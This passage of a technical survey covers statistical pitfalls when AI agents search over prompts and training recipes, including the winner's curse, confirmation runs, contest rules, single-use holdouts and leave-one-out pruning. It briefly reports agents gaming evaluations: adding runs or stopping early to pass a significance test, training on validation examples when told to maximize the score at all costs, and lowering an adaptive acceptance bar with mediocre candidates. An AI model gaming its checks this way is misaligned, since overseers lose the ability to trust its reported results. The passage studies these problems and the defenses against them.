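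### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured this overestimate in loops with much smaller validation sets. In each of 20 rounds, a Qwen model was given its current instructions and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instructions. The loop scored all four on the same validation set and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then measured the true accuracy of the result on 600 items that the loop never used.

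The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K). For the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses in advance and ran each setting eight times.

With 16 validation items, the final validation score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. This is roughly what one would expect from sampling error, because the standard error of a score is up to 12.5 points with 16 items and up to about 3.1 points with 256.

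The error also grew as the loop reused its validation set. The table shows how many points too high the current instructions scored, minus the same error for the starting instructions.

| Validation items | Rounds 1 to 3 | Rounds 4 to 10 | Rounds 11 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

More validation items sometimes led to better instructions as well as more accurate scores. On TREC, increasing the validation set from 16 to 256 items raised the held-out gain from about 14 points to 24 for a 1.5B model, and from 14 to 20 for a 7B model. GSM8K showed no clear improvement. On Banking77, loops with 16 items raised their validation scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

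Hu and Tang also tested two published tools for improving instructions. GEPA has a model review its mistakes and rewrite the instructions, then returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a set of instructions, then searches among them. The table compares validation gains with held-out gains, in percentage points. The loop in the first four rows used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and started from instructions that were already good.

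| Search | Task | Validation items | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, good start | TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop, good start | Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop, good start | TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, good start | Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, simple start | TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, simple start | Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, simple start | GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
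| GEPA, good start | TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, good start | Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA, good start | TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, good start | Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The overestimate matters most when the starting point is already good, because little real improvement is left to find. With 16 items and a good starting point, GEPA measured a gain of 25 points on each of the two tasks, and at least 20 of those points were luck.

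MIPROv2 was less biased but could still select instructions worse than the original ones. On Banking77 with 16 validation items, its validation scores showed a gain of 5 points, but the instructions it returned were 1.6 points worse than the originals. On TREC, using 256 items instead of 16 raised its held-out gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points. GEPA did not benefit from larger validation sets, perhaps because they left less of its budget for finding new candidates. With a budget of 1,000 evaluations, it found only three candidates when it used 256 items.

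### How a lucky current best raises the bar

Autoresearch can reject later improvements if the current best owes part of its score to a lucky training run or to luck in the validation items. This happens because the error in a measured gain is the candidate's luck minus the luck of the current best.

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 60% with its current instructions but happened to get 12 of the 16 validation items right, or 75%. New instructions would raise its true accuracy to 65%, but the loop will accept them only if the model gets at least 13 items right. If the model's results with the two versions are independent, this happens only about 13% of the time. If the model had scored a typical 10 out of 16 with the current instructions, the chance of acceptance would be 49%.

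Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. They found that validation scores overstated the gains from changes accepted later in a run, but by less than a model that assumes fresh validation items would predict. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7. This is consistent with a higher bar for accepting changes, which also keeps out some useless ones.

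It is less clear that the higher bar makes the loop miss real improvements. In a separate set of runs, 61% of candidates appeared to be improvements in the first round, but only 1.7% did after the tenth. The share that improved held-out accuracy by more than 1.8 points fell almost as much, from 32% to 2.3%, so there may have been few good candidates left. Another 14% of the late candidates showed held-out gains too small to distinguish from zero. Drawing new validation items every round would remove the effect, but it didn't improve the final result in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it.

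For changes to a training recipe, the effect of a lucky score depends on where the luck came from. Luck in a training run disappears when the agent retrains, so each later candidate has to overcome all of it. Running the current recipe again corrects the score to beat. With luck in the validation text, later candidates probably inherit much of it because they keep most of the current recipe. This luck therefore raises the score to beat by less relative to later candidates, but running the recipe again doesn't correct it.

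### Stricter rules and a separate audit

In Hu and Tang's main study, none of three stricter acceptance rules beat simple acceptance over whole runs. The three were an ordinary significance test, a Bayesian threshold based on earlier pilot runs, and a rule that chose a candidate on half of the validation items and confirmed it on the other half.

With 16 items, the significance test accepted only three changes in 32 runs and missed 7.4 and 12.3 points of possible gain on TREC. On average, the Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points below simple acceptance and the confirmation rule ended 1.6 points below it, but neither difference was statistically significant. One possible reason is that luck had raised the current best score, which already made simple acceptance stricter.

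These results are less favorable to strict rules than ZayxShawn's experiments with PACE, in which simple acceptance sometimes made the model worse. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in their early runs but not in the main study. On Banking77, where there was little to gain, most changes made under simple acceptance did no lasting harm.

A separate audit corrected the reported gain much better. Hu and Tang scored the starting instructions and the current ones on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. For loops with 16 validation items, this reduced the average bias from 10.8 points to zero and the root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The audit needed 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search.

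Shrinkage, which needs no new data, also removed almost all of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. Shrinkage can't correct luck that all the candidates share. Even the audit's error of 5.7 points was almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2. Hu and Tang therefore estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

### From instructions to training recipes

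Hu and Tang's loops changed only instructions, not how a model was trained, but the basic statistics should also apply to training changes. Reusing a small validation set inflates the score of the current best candidate, and data kept out of the search can measure that inflation. The figure of 13 to 20 points is unlikely to apply, because it comes from validation sets of 16 items, while language-model training usually has millions of validation tokens.

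Run noise is likely to be a larger source of luck than the validation text. Suppose that luck in the validation text typically shifts the difference between two recipes by 0.0004 nats, and run noise shifts it by 0.0013. The best of 1,000 useless changes would then appear to gain about 0.0044 nats. Retraining with new seeds would remove about 0.0040 of that gain, leaving the 0.0004 that came from the validation text. This remainder would be larger if the validation file were small or unusual.

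Larger validation sets are also more practical when the candidates are training changes. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the candidates used much of the budget, so a larger validation set left less for the search. An agent that trains a model for several minutes can usually score much more text with little extra compute. However, an audit takes more compute than in their study because it also needs new training runs.

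Bertran and colleagues provide more direct evidence about training. Their agents, based on Claude Opus, edited training scripts for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modeling, with validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. Some searches ran for several hundred rounds. Validation and held-out scores stayed close on all eight tasks. Agents that were told only whether each model beat the best so far did at least as well as those that saw exact scores.

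Bertran and colleagues then checked whether the improvements depended on quirks of the validation set. They summarized each improved recipe in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent, which had the training data but no access to the validation set or the original code. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent's model matched the original to within 5%. Since the new agent trained its own model, the comparison also tested whether the original result depended on a lucky run.

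The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. Many trained directly on those examples. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. New agents working from short summaries could not reproduce any of these 38.

The experiments are good evidence against large-scale overfitting when agents see only scores. But a 5% tolerance is too loose to rule out small errors, which matter because the whole improvement in Karpathy's overnight session was 2.8%.

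### Why long agent searches sometimes get worse

Some research agents have done worse on held-out data the longer they searched, and earlier work blamed overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) tested this explanation with Meta agents that write and train complete solutions to 30 Kaggle competitions. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, held-out performance peaked early and then declined. On average, their solutions beat 56.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72 hours.

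Hambardzumyan and colleagues then changed the evaluation. They set aside one fixed part of the data for scoring every candidate and another for choosing the final solution, and they hid the labels of both from the agents. A separate program calculated all the scores. With these changes, the average rose from 71.8% after 24 hours to 76.0% after 72 hours.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested whether the agents had overfitted to the search data by also using that data to choose the final solution. If overfitting were the main problem, the chosen solutions should have performed worse on held-out data over time. Instead, their held-out performance kept improving, and it was almost as good as that of solutions chosen with data the search had never used. They concluded that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier decline. Agents had kept solutions that scored well because of a lucky split of the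 data, and sometimes a bug in the scoring code had produced a perfect score that no later solution could beat.

This conclusion fits the evidence, but a lucky split of the data still causes a winner's curse. The experiment suggests that most of this luck came from inconsistent scoring, not from reusing the same examples. It doesn't show which evaluation change helped most. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem when agents have more compute.

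Choosing the final solution remains difficult. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that in experiments with an earlier agent, AIRA-dojo, choosing by test score instead of validation score raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. With AIRA2's fixed evaluation, choosing by test score would have raised the average ranking by only about 4 points. Both figures overstate how much a better selection method could gain, because the highest test score is partly due to luck on the test set.

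## Confirming winners with fresh runs and untouched data

An agent that can't repeat every run can test changes in two stages. It gives every change one run, then reruns only the promising ones and judges them on the new runs alone.

### A cheap screen, then repeated runs

In the main example, the agent ran each of the 1,000 changes once, and about 62 passed a test at the 5% level, of which 13 are real and 49 useless. The agent now trains each of these 62 eight more times with new seeds. Averaging eight runs cuts the noise from 0.0013 nats to 0.00046, so a change needs an average gain of only 0.0011 nats to pass a test at the 1% level. Nearly all 13 real changes pass, because their true gain is 0.0026 nats. Each useless change has a 1% chance of passing, so the expected number that pass is about 0.5.

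The whole procedure takes 1,000 + 62 × 8, or about 1,500 runs. At five minutes each, that is 125 GPU-hours. Giving all 1,000 changes eight runs each would take 8,000 runs, or 667 GPU-hours. It would find all 20 real changes, but a 1% test would also accept about ten useless ones.

To get this saving, the agent misses seven real changes. They are as good as the other 13, but their single screening run was unlucky, so the agent never repeats them. If the agent loosens the screen and repeats every change with a measured gain above 0.0013 nats, 17 real changes pass, but so do 156 useless ones, and the total rises to about 2,400 runs.

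The agent must leave the screening run out of the final average. The 49 useless changes passed the screen by luck, and their screening runs show an average gain of 0.0027 nats. Averaging that run with the eight fresh ones would make a useless change look 0.0003 nats better than it is. This small bias would raise the share of useless changes that pass the 1% test to about 4%, so on average about two would pass instead of 0.5.

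A useless change can score well because it happens to suit the validation text, and fresh seeds don't remove that luck. If it typically shifts a comparison by 0.0004 nats, as assumed before, it is almost as large as the noise in an eight-run average. If the agent scores the confirmation runs on the same text as the screen, about five useless changes will pass. Scoring them on new text, and raising the threshold to 0.0014 nats to allow for luck in that text too, brings the number of useless changes that pass back to about 0.6.

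Picking the best of the confirmed changes brings back the winner's curse on a smaller scale. If 13 changes each had a true gain of 0.0026 nats, the highest of their eight-run averages would be about 0.0034 nats. To report the gain of its single best change, an agent needs to do another set of runs or shrink the estimate.

### Successive halving

Testing can have more than two stages. *Successive halving*, a common method for tuning model settings, works as follows:

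1. Give every candidate a small amount of compute.
2. Rank the candidates and drop the worse half.
3. Give each survivor more compute, and repeat until few are left.

In model tuning, the extra compute usually goes to longer training, which risks dropping changes that help only late in a run. To reduce run noise, the agent can use the compute for runs with new seeds instead. In the main example, suppose each survivor gets one new run per round and the agent ranks the candidates on that run alone. Four rounds take 1,875 runs and reduce 1,000 candidates to 62, of which about 18 are real. A single screen that kept the same number had only 13 real ones. Repeated halving keeps more of them because it drops a real change only when bad luck in a single run puts it in the bottom half, which seldom happens.

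Halving keeps half the candidates even if all of them are useless, so it still needs a proper test at the end. The table compares several designs for the main example, each ending with eight fresh runs and a test at the 1% level.

| Design | Total runs | Real changes confirmed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% screen | 1,500 | 13 | 0.5 |
| Looser screen (gain above 0.0013 nats) | 2,400 | 17 | 1.6 |
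| Looser screen, then a 5% test on three fresh runs | 1,700 | 16 | 0.1 |
| Four rounds of halving | 2,400 | 18 | 0.4 |
| No screen | 8,000 | 20 | 10 |

The three-run stage in the third design takes little compute and removes 95% of the useless changes that passed the loose screen. This design uses only 200 more runs than the first and finds three more real changes with fewer false positives.

### What public contests require

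Contests in training small models have had to write rules to account for random variation between runs, because entrants compete over very small differences. The best known is the nanoGPT speedrun, which Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) describe in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Entrants try to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. To claim a new record, they must submit enough run logs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28.

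The test compares each entry with a fixed number, so luck in the previous record doesn't affect it. With run noise of 0.0013 nats, a recipe whose true average loss is 3.278 needs about five runs to have an 80% chance of passing, while one that averages 3.279 needs 17. An entrant can avoid these extra runs by training slightly longer, which lowers the loss but makes the entry slower.

The rule doesn't fix the number of runs an entrant must submit, so an entrant could check the p-value after every run and stop as soon as it falls below 1%. For a recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28, ten such checks raise the chance of passing from 1% to about 4%. All records also use the same 10.5 million validation tokens, and the rule doesn't correct for a recipe that does well on those tokens by chance.

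OpenAI's Parameter Golf, which ended on May 1, 2026, added a minimum improvement. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a model that, together with its code, fit in 16 megabytes. A new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the improvement was at least that large. Speedups that left the machine learning unchanged didn't need this evidence. Entrants could also be disqualified for searching for lucky seeds.

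The margin gives far more protection than the p-value alone. Six runs of one leading entry had a standard deviation of about 0.002 nats. With three runs on each side, an entry would need a measured gain of about 0.009 nats to pass, more than five standard errors above zero. Even thousands of useless entries would be unlikely to produce a false record. But an entry needs a true gain of about 0.010 nats to have an 80% chance of passing, so entrants have to combine several small improvements before submitting. None of the 20 real changes in the main example would qualify alone.

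The organizers later accepted much weaker evidence. In April, a maintainer of the contest's code repository rebuilt the list of records using a cutoff of p < 0.25 (cocohearts, 2026, *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix*). The new top entry had a p-value of 0.188 against a rerun of the previous record. Its author calculated a lead of about 0.0015 nats, less than a third of the original margin.

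A useless entry passes a p < 0.25 test one time in four, but fresh runs supported this one. Another participant had trained the recipe three more times, and those runs averaged 1.0604 bits per byte, slightly better than the submission's 1.0611. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* (2026), the organizers independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. Participants sent more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, sometimes hundreds in a day, and OpenAI built an automated reviewer to flag the ones that needed human attention.

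Repeating a run can't expose every mistake. In the final audit, a participant noticed that one leading entry used custom training data, prepared with a default setting that left in 40,000 of the 50,000 validation documents. Every run with a new seed would have benefited from the same leak. The maintainers excluded the entry.

### Eight fixed seeds for AI agents

Prime Intellect built a stricter version of the speedrun's test for its August 2026 study of AI agents as researchers. The study covered 153 autonomous runs by 18 frontier models, and the runs lasted up to eight days. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents worked on the speedrun's optimizer track, where the goal is to reach a loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps. They started from a baseline that needed 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps.

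An agent could screen ideas by any method, but to claim a record it had to run a command that trained the recipe eight times, on seeds it could not change, and saved the source code with all eight losses. A program that the agent could not edit accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859.

Prime Intellect set the bar 0.00141 nats below 3.28 so that a recipe would have only about a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck. That chance corresponds to a margin of 3.09 standard errors, so the standard error of an eight-run average must be about 0.00046 nats. Multiplying by the square root of eight gives the run noise of 0.0013 nats used in the main example. The ordinary leaderboard had accepted the same baseline at 3,250 steps, 40 fewer than it needed to pass this bar.

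These rules were introduced because some agents in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test or stopped runs too early. Always requiring eight runs prevents agents from adding runs until the average looks good. With fixed seeds, resubmitting an identical recipe gives almost the same result. Prime Intellect also had a language model audit every run hourly, but ended the audits after hundreds of reports showed no cheating.

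The instructions gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the run noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. In 42, the agent also discovered that results varied less when runs shared a seed, which led several models to compare recipes on a shared seed. The link between measuring noise and doing well doesn't show that one caused the other, since a stronger model is likely to do both.

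Prime Intellect found that almost all the models had similar ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after one seed, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful kind of normalization because of its own bugs. Stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. One agent asked a helper to design "1-run screens followed by 8-run confirmation", which is the two-stage procedure described above.

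The stronger models also went back to ideas they had rejected. Claude Opus 5 set a record by returning to an optimizer setting after the rest of the recipe had changed. Retesting can also recover improvements that were rejected by chance. In the main example, screening the 938 rejected changes again and confirming the new winners would find four or five of the seven missed improvements. Each would take about 290 runs to find, compared with about 115 for each of the first 13, because fewer real improvements are left.

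Claude Fable 5 had the best result, 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. Opus 5 reached 2,920 and Kimi K3 reached 2,930. The eight-run test measures the recipes well, but the results are less reliable as measurements of the models, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the best one after about 24 hours. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart at that point. If that is the average gap and the results follow a bell curve, the best of three would be about 40 steps ahead of the model's average run. The ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is therefore weak evidence of which is the better researcher, but Fable 5's lead of nearly 200 is much harder to explain by luck.

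### How retries defeat a fixed bar

A bar that a useless recipe passes once in a thousand attempts is strict for one claim, but an agent can make many. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^k

If each useless change independently has a 0.1% chance of passing the confirmation test, the chance that at least one passes is about 10% after 100 attempts, 50% after 693 and 63% after 1,000. An agent could make that many attempts without trying to cheat, just by submitting every variation it thinks of.

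Fixed seeds stop an agent from getting a new result by resubmitting the same recipe, but a trivial edit can change the course of training and give a new chance result on the same seeds. If the agent also submits only recipes that passed a 5% screen on one of the final test's seeds, the chance of a false pass rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 6 in 1,000. Screening runs should therefore use different seeds from the final test.

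Retries help only recipes whose true average is close to the passing threshold. The one in a thousand figure applies to a recipe with a true average of exactly 3.28. If the true average is 3.2805, the chance is about 1 in 70,000, and a thousand attempts would have only about a 1.4% chance of producing a pass. In the speedrun, retries can therefore save a few training steps but can't turn a bad recipe into a record. They are more dangerous when a change only has to beat the baseline, because a change with no effect is then exactly on the borderline, and most candidates may have no effect.

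At the end of Parameter Golf, participants argued over this problem under cocohearts (2026), *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows*. One entrant, codemath3000, had filed six versions of a recipe in the last minutes before the deadline, finished training them afterwards, then withdrew five and kept the best. Another participant, andrewbaggio1, objected that this was selection after the fact, and that anyone could file many untested entries at the deadline and later present the winner as the intended one.

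codemath3000 replied that the six were not a broad search. They combined two existing recipes with two changes that had already helped elsewhere, used separately or together, and there had been no time to test them first. Three of the withdrawn entries were based on a recipe that others had trouble reproducing, and the other two included a change that turned out to hurt. The maintainers accepted the remaining entry, because its code was public before the deadline.

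The reply gives good reason to think the ideas were sensible, but six attempts are enough to matter when the margins are this small. With the run noise seen in April, the best of six equally good recipes, averaged over three runs each, would look about 0.0007 bits per byte better than it is. That equals the lead the April record's author had calculated for it. If all six were useless, at least one would pass a p < 0.25 test 82% of the time. At the original level of p < 0.01, the chance would be 6%, even without the extra margin.

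### Counting attempts

The simplest remedy is to record every attempt and apply a Bonferroni correction. To keep the chance of any false pass at 1% over 1,000 attempts, Prime Intellect would only have to lower its eight-run threshold from 3.27859 to about 3.278.

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, built a rising bar into agents that search for trading strategies. Their score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return of a strategy divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The bar estimates the best score that luck alone would produce:

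bar = √V × K(N), where K(N) is roughly √(2 ln N)

Here N is the number of strategies tried so far and V is the variance of their scores. The search accepts a strategy only if it beats the bar, and checks it again against the final bar when the search ends.

Gençay showed that an agent could lower this bar by testing more strategies. An average strategy adds one to N, which raises K slightly, but it also makes the scores less spread out, which lowers V. To a first approximation, the bar changes by a fraction

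−(1/2N) × (1 − 1/ln N)

which is negative once N is at least three. If an agent has tried 100 strategies and adds 100 more that all score exactly the average, the bar falls by about 23%. A mediocre strategy from earlier in the search might then pass. Gençay proposed two defenses: setting a minimum for V before the search, and never letting the bar fall. Both worked in a controlled test.

In 36 of the 37 searches with the bar, the agents reported that they had found nothing they could certify. They reported a strategy in all 16 searches without it. On later data, no group of searches had returns clearly above zero, so the bar changed what the agents reported more than what they found. The bar could also save compute, because a search that stopped once the bar had stayed above its best score for several trials reached the same result after eight or nine strategies instead of 100.

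An agent that tests training changes can avoid the problem with V by measuring run noise from repeats of the baseline. The bar then depends on that noise and the number of attempts, so adding mediocre candidates can only raise it. Near-duplicates should also be counted differently in the two fields. Gençay found that 100 strategies behaved like only six to eight independent ones, because similar strategies make similar trades on the same historical prices. Two nearly identical training recipes still get separate noise from their separate runs, so an agent should count both.

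Correcting for the number of attempts can't fix a test that leaks the answer. In Gençay's earlier *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a strategy with access to future prices had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every statistical correction, because no plausible number of attempts would produce such a score by luck.

### Holdouts that open once

Another remedy is to reserve some held-out data for a single final test. If someone sees the result and then goes back to improve the candidate, that data becomes another validation set.

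Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, enforces this rule in software for a language model that proposes trading strategies. Historical prices are divided by date into a discovery period, a validation period and a final holdout:

1. The system rejects duplicates and near-duplicates before testing them, so a budget of 50 trials pays for 50 different ideas.
2. Strategies that pass every requirement on the discovery data compete for a shortlist of at most three.
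3. The system tests the shortlist on the validation data, with a stricter threshold if there is more than one candidate.
4. Before opening the holdout, it writes a permanent record that the holdout has been used. If the program then crashes, there is no second try.

In one campaign, the model's thirteenth run produced a rule for selling options on a Nasdaq-100 fund on Mondays and Tuesdays. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 on the discovery data and 3.34 on the validation data. On the holdout, the ratio fell to 0.26 and average profit per trade fell by about 90%. The rule still met eight of the nine requirements there, but Zhang rejected it because all nine were compulsory.

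The drop from 3.34 to 0.26 shows how convincing a false lead can look after two rounds of testing, but luck in the search may not explain all of it. The holdout covered a later six months, and the market may have changed. Six months is also a short test. If the ratios are annualized, as is usual, each six-month figure has a standard error of about 1.4, and the drop is only about one and a half times its own standard error.

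Zhang also describes a warning sign that needs no holdout, which is that opposite strategies both appear to work. Among 232 simple rules for trading funds, four passed the discovery stage. Some were to buy after prices had risen for 20 days, and others were to buy after they had fallen. Prices rose during most of the period, so buying at almost any time looked good. The three rules that went on to validation all failed. If both a higher and a lower learning rate seem to beat the baseline, the baseline run was most likely unlucky.

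A used holdout can't be replaced until more market history accumulates, so Zhang tries not to waste one. When a group of popular chart-reading rules all did worse than a baseline of zero in validation, he left their holdout unopened because the result could not change the decision. In another campaign, he opened the holdout before he had measured trading costs properly, and he now requires those measurements first.

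*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, applied the same idea to autoresearch. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. They ran 661 experiments across three separate searches and kept a change whenever it reduced the forecast error for 2000 to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, so the agents could not have found it in their files. Shin then scored each final method on this data once.

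The table compares each method's typical error with that of a simple average of the forecasts. The p-values are for the holdout.

| Search | Experiments | Error on search data | Error on holdout | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14% lower | 5% lower | 0.18 |
| 2 | 228 | 49% lower | 19% lower | 0.13 |
| 3 | 201 | 19% lower | 9% higher | 0.85 |

Every method did worse on the holdout than on the search data, and the one from the third search did worse than the simple average. Two earlier versions from that search had a smaller advantage on the search data, about 13%, but were only 0.5% and 2% worse than the simple average on the holdout. The later changes improved the score the agent could see but made the forecasts worse. In the second search, most of the gain that remained on the holdout came from one step, which adjusts each forecast for the most recent error.

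The results for the first two searches are encouraging but weak, since neither p-value is below 5%. The holdout contains only 36 quarters, and errors in neighboring quarters are related. Shin adds that a language model may remember economic events from the holdout period even if the data isn't in its files.

Single-use holdouts suit model training better than trading or economics, because unused text is plentiful and an agent can start new training runs whenever it has the compute. A team could set aside a separate block of text for each claim and discard it after one use. A good result would still apply only to the recipe and model size that the agent tested.

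## Whether kept changes still help when combined and scaled up

A keep-if-better loop builds each accepted change into the next baseline, so a change accepted by mistake stays in the recipe, and the agent tests every later change on top of it.

### How harmful changes pile up

Suppose a change truly raises the loss by 0.0005 nats. The agent tests it once, with run noise of 0.0013 nats, and accepts it if its loss is lower than the current recipe's average. The agent estimates that average well by rerunning the recipe after every accepted change, so a lucky score doesn't make later changes harder to accept. The harmful change passes 35% of the time, and when it does, it appears to lower the loss by 0.0009 nats on average.

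The agent may later try the reverse edit, which truly improves on the damaged baseline by 0.0005 nats. When the agent accepts this edit, the measured gain averages 0.0012 nats. The log then contains two improvements totaling 0.0021 nats, although the recipe is back where it started.

Suppose the agent tests 100 changes whose effects add up. Ten lower the loss by 0.0026 nats each, and the other 90 raise it by 0.0005 nats each. On average, the agent keeps 9.8 of the good changes and 31.5 of the harmful ones. The measured gains in its log add up to 0.054 nats, but the combined recipe is only 0.0096 nats better than the original.

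Eight new runs of each recipe would put this improvement about 15 standard errors above zero. The improvement is real, but the test measures only the combined effect of the kept changes. Three quarters of those changes make the recipe worse, and without them it would gain 0.025 nats. Karpathy's 11% saving likewise confirms only that his agent's 20 changes help as a group.

The table compares this loop with a 5% test and with a loop that later tries removing each kept change once.

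| Rule | Good changes kept | Harmful changes kept | True gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any positive result | 9.8 | 31.5 | 0.0096 |
| Keep results that pass a 5% test | 6.4 | 1.9 | 0.016 |
| Keep any positive result, then try removing each change | 9.6 | 11.0 | 0.019 |

### Prime Intellect's May 2026 campaign

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes a campaign, earlier than the August study of 18 models, in which agents built long stacks of changes. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code worked on the speedrun's optimizer track for two weeks, completing about 10,000 training runs and using about 14,000 H200 hours. Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990 at the time.

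The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but many of the ideas they used came from people. Claude Code's best recipe included Contra-Muon, an optimizer variant that a human contributor had published. The agent found it only after Prime Intellect restarted a stopped session. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

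Both agents tended to add parts and seldom tried removing them. Prime Intellect thinks they had a poor understanding of how the parts interacted. Rounds of removal made up only about 5% of all runs, but an especially thorough one improved Claude Code's record by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record. Prime Intellect attributes this gain to removing harmful parts, though the agent also retuned some settings in that round, which may explain part of it.

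In the August study, the stronger models retested the parts of a recipe after every merge and, on their own initiative, removed those that had stopped helping. According to Prime Intellect, Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new kind of normalization made them useless.

### Leave-one-out removal

The usual way to check the members of a stack is leave-one-out removal:

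1. Train the complete recipe several times to find its average loss.
2. Take out one change, keep all the others, and train again.
3. Mark the change for removal if the loss did not rise.
4. Repeat this for every other change, then test the shortened recipe as a whole.

In the example with 100 changes, the stack contains about 41 of them. Testing the stack with each change removed in turn catches about 20 of the harmful ones, because removing a harmful change lowers the measured loss 65% of the time. It also discards about 0.2 good changes on average. These 41 runs double the true gain, from 0.0096 nats to 0.019, because a harmful change now stays only if noise hides its harm in both the original test and the removal run.

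Single removal runs are less reliable when the real improvements are small. A change that truly gains 0.0005 nats will look useless or harmful in 35% of removal runs, and in those cases the agent will drop it. A test with 80% power would take 42 runs per change, or about 1,700 for the whole stack.

Pruning is also a search, so its results need to be confirmed with fresh runs too. If none of the 41 changes had any effect, noise would still make the best-looking removal appear to lower the loss by about 0.0028 nats.

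Interactions between changes cause a different problem. If two changes do the same job, removing either one does no harm, but removing both does. An agent should therefore remove one, update the recipe and test the other again. Changes can also depend on each other. In the August study, Claude Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were worse individually but better together. Leave-one-out removal can check such a pair once it is in the recipe, but a loop that adds one change at a time would usually reject both changes. A stack of 41 changes contains 820 pairs, so testing them all would take a lot of compute.

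Some parts of a training setup have no effect because the code ignores them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes a speedrun setting that compiled code had silently ignored for months. An AI system called Station found the bug.

### Real gains that don't transfer

A change can also fail later because its gain, though not due to luck, doesn't transfer. Such a gain holds with new seeds and new data but disappears when the model size, training length, code or task changes.

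In a small example from August, Kimi K3 changed the formula that the baseline optimizer, Muon, uses to make each weight update about equally strong in every direction. In a simulation, the new formula kept the strengths between 0.999 and 1.001, compared with 0.68 to 1.13 for the standard one. This was a direct calculation, so the improvement couldn't have come from a lucky seed. But in a real training run, the new formula gave a loss 0.0021 nats worse than the standard one. With one run of each, this doesn't prove that the new formula is harmful, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

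Many published improvements have similarly failed to transfer. Researchers have proposed many modifications to the transformer, the network design used in most language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 of these modifications in one codebase, mostly with the same training settings, against a baseline with 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement.

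Noise between runs can't explain the whole pattern. The baseline's loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 nats across five short runs, while SwiGLU, which changes the formula each layer uses to process signals, lowered the loss by 0.055 nats. The modifications that helped were mostly minor, used more parameters or computation, or came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used. The success of that last group suggests that some gains depend on implementation details.

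To check for mistakes in their code, Narang and colleagues asked the creators of 12 modifications to review it, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one modification, the Universal Transformer, to see whether better settings would help. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265 nats but stayed above the baseline's 2.182. Because this was only one case, tuning might have helped other failed modifications beat the baseline. The study also doesn't show how many of the original gains were luck, because that would require repeating each experiment in its original setting.

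*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer modifications on models with 1.2 billion parameters, scoring each by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Six beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations of run noise, and two of these passed a Bonferroni correction. The correction is somewhat lenient because it treats a noise estimate from three baseline runs as exact.

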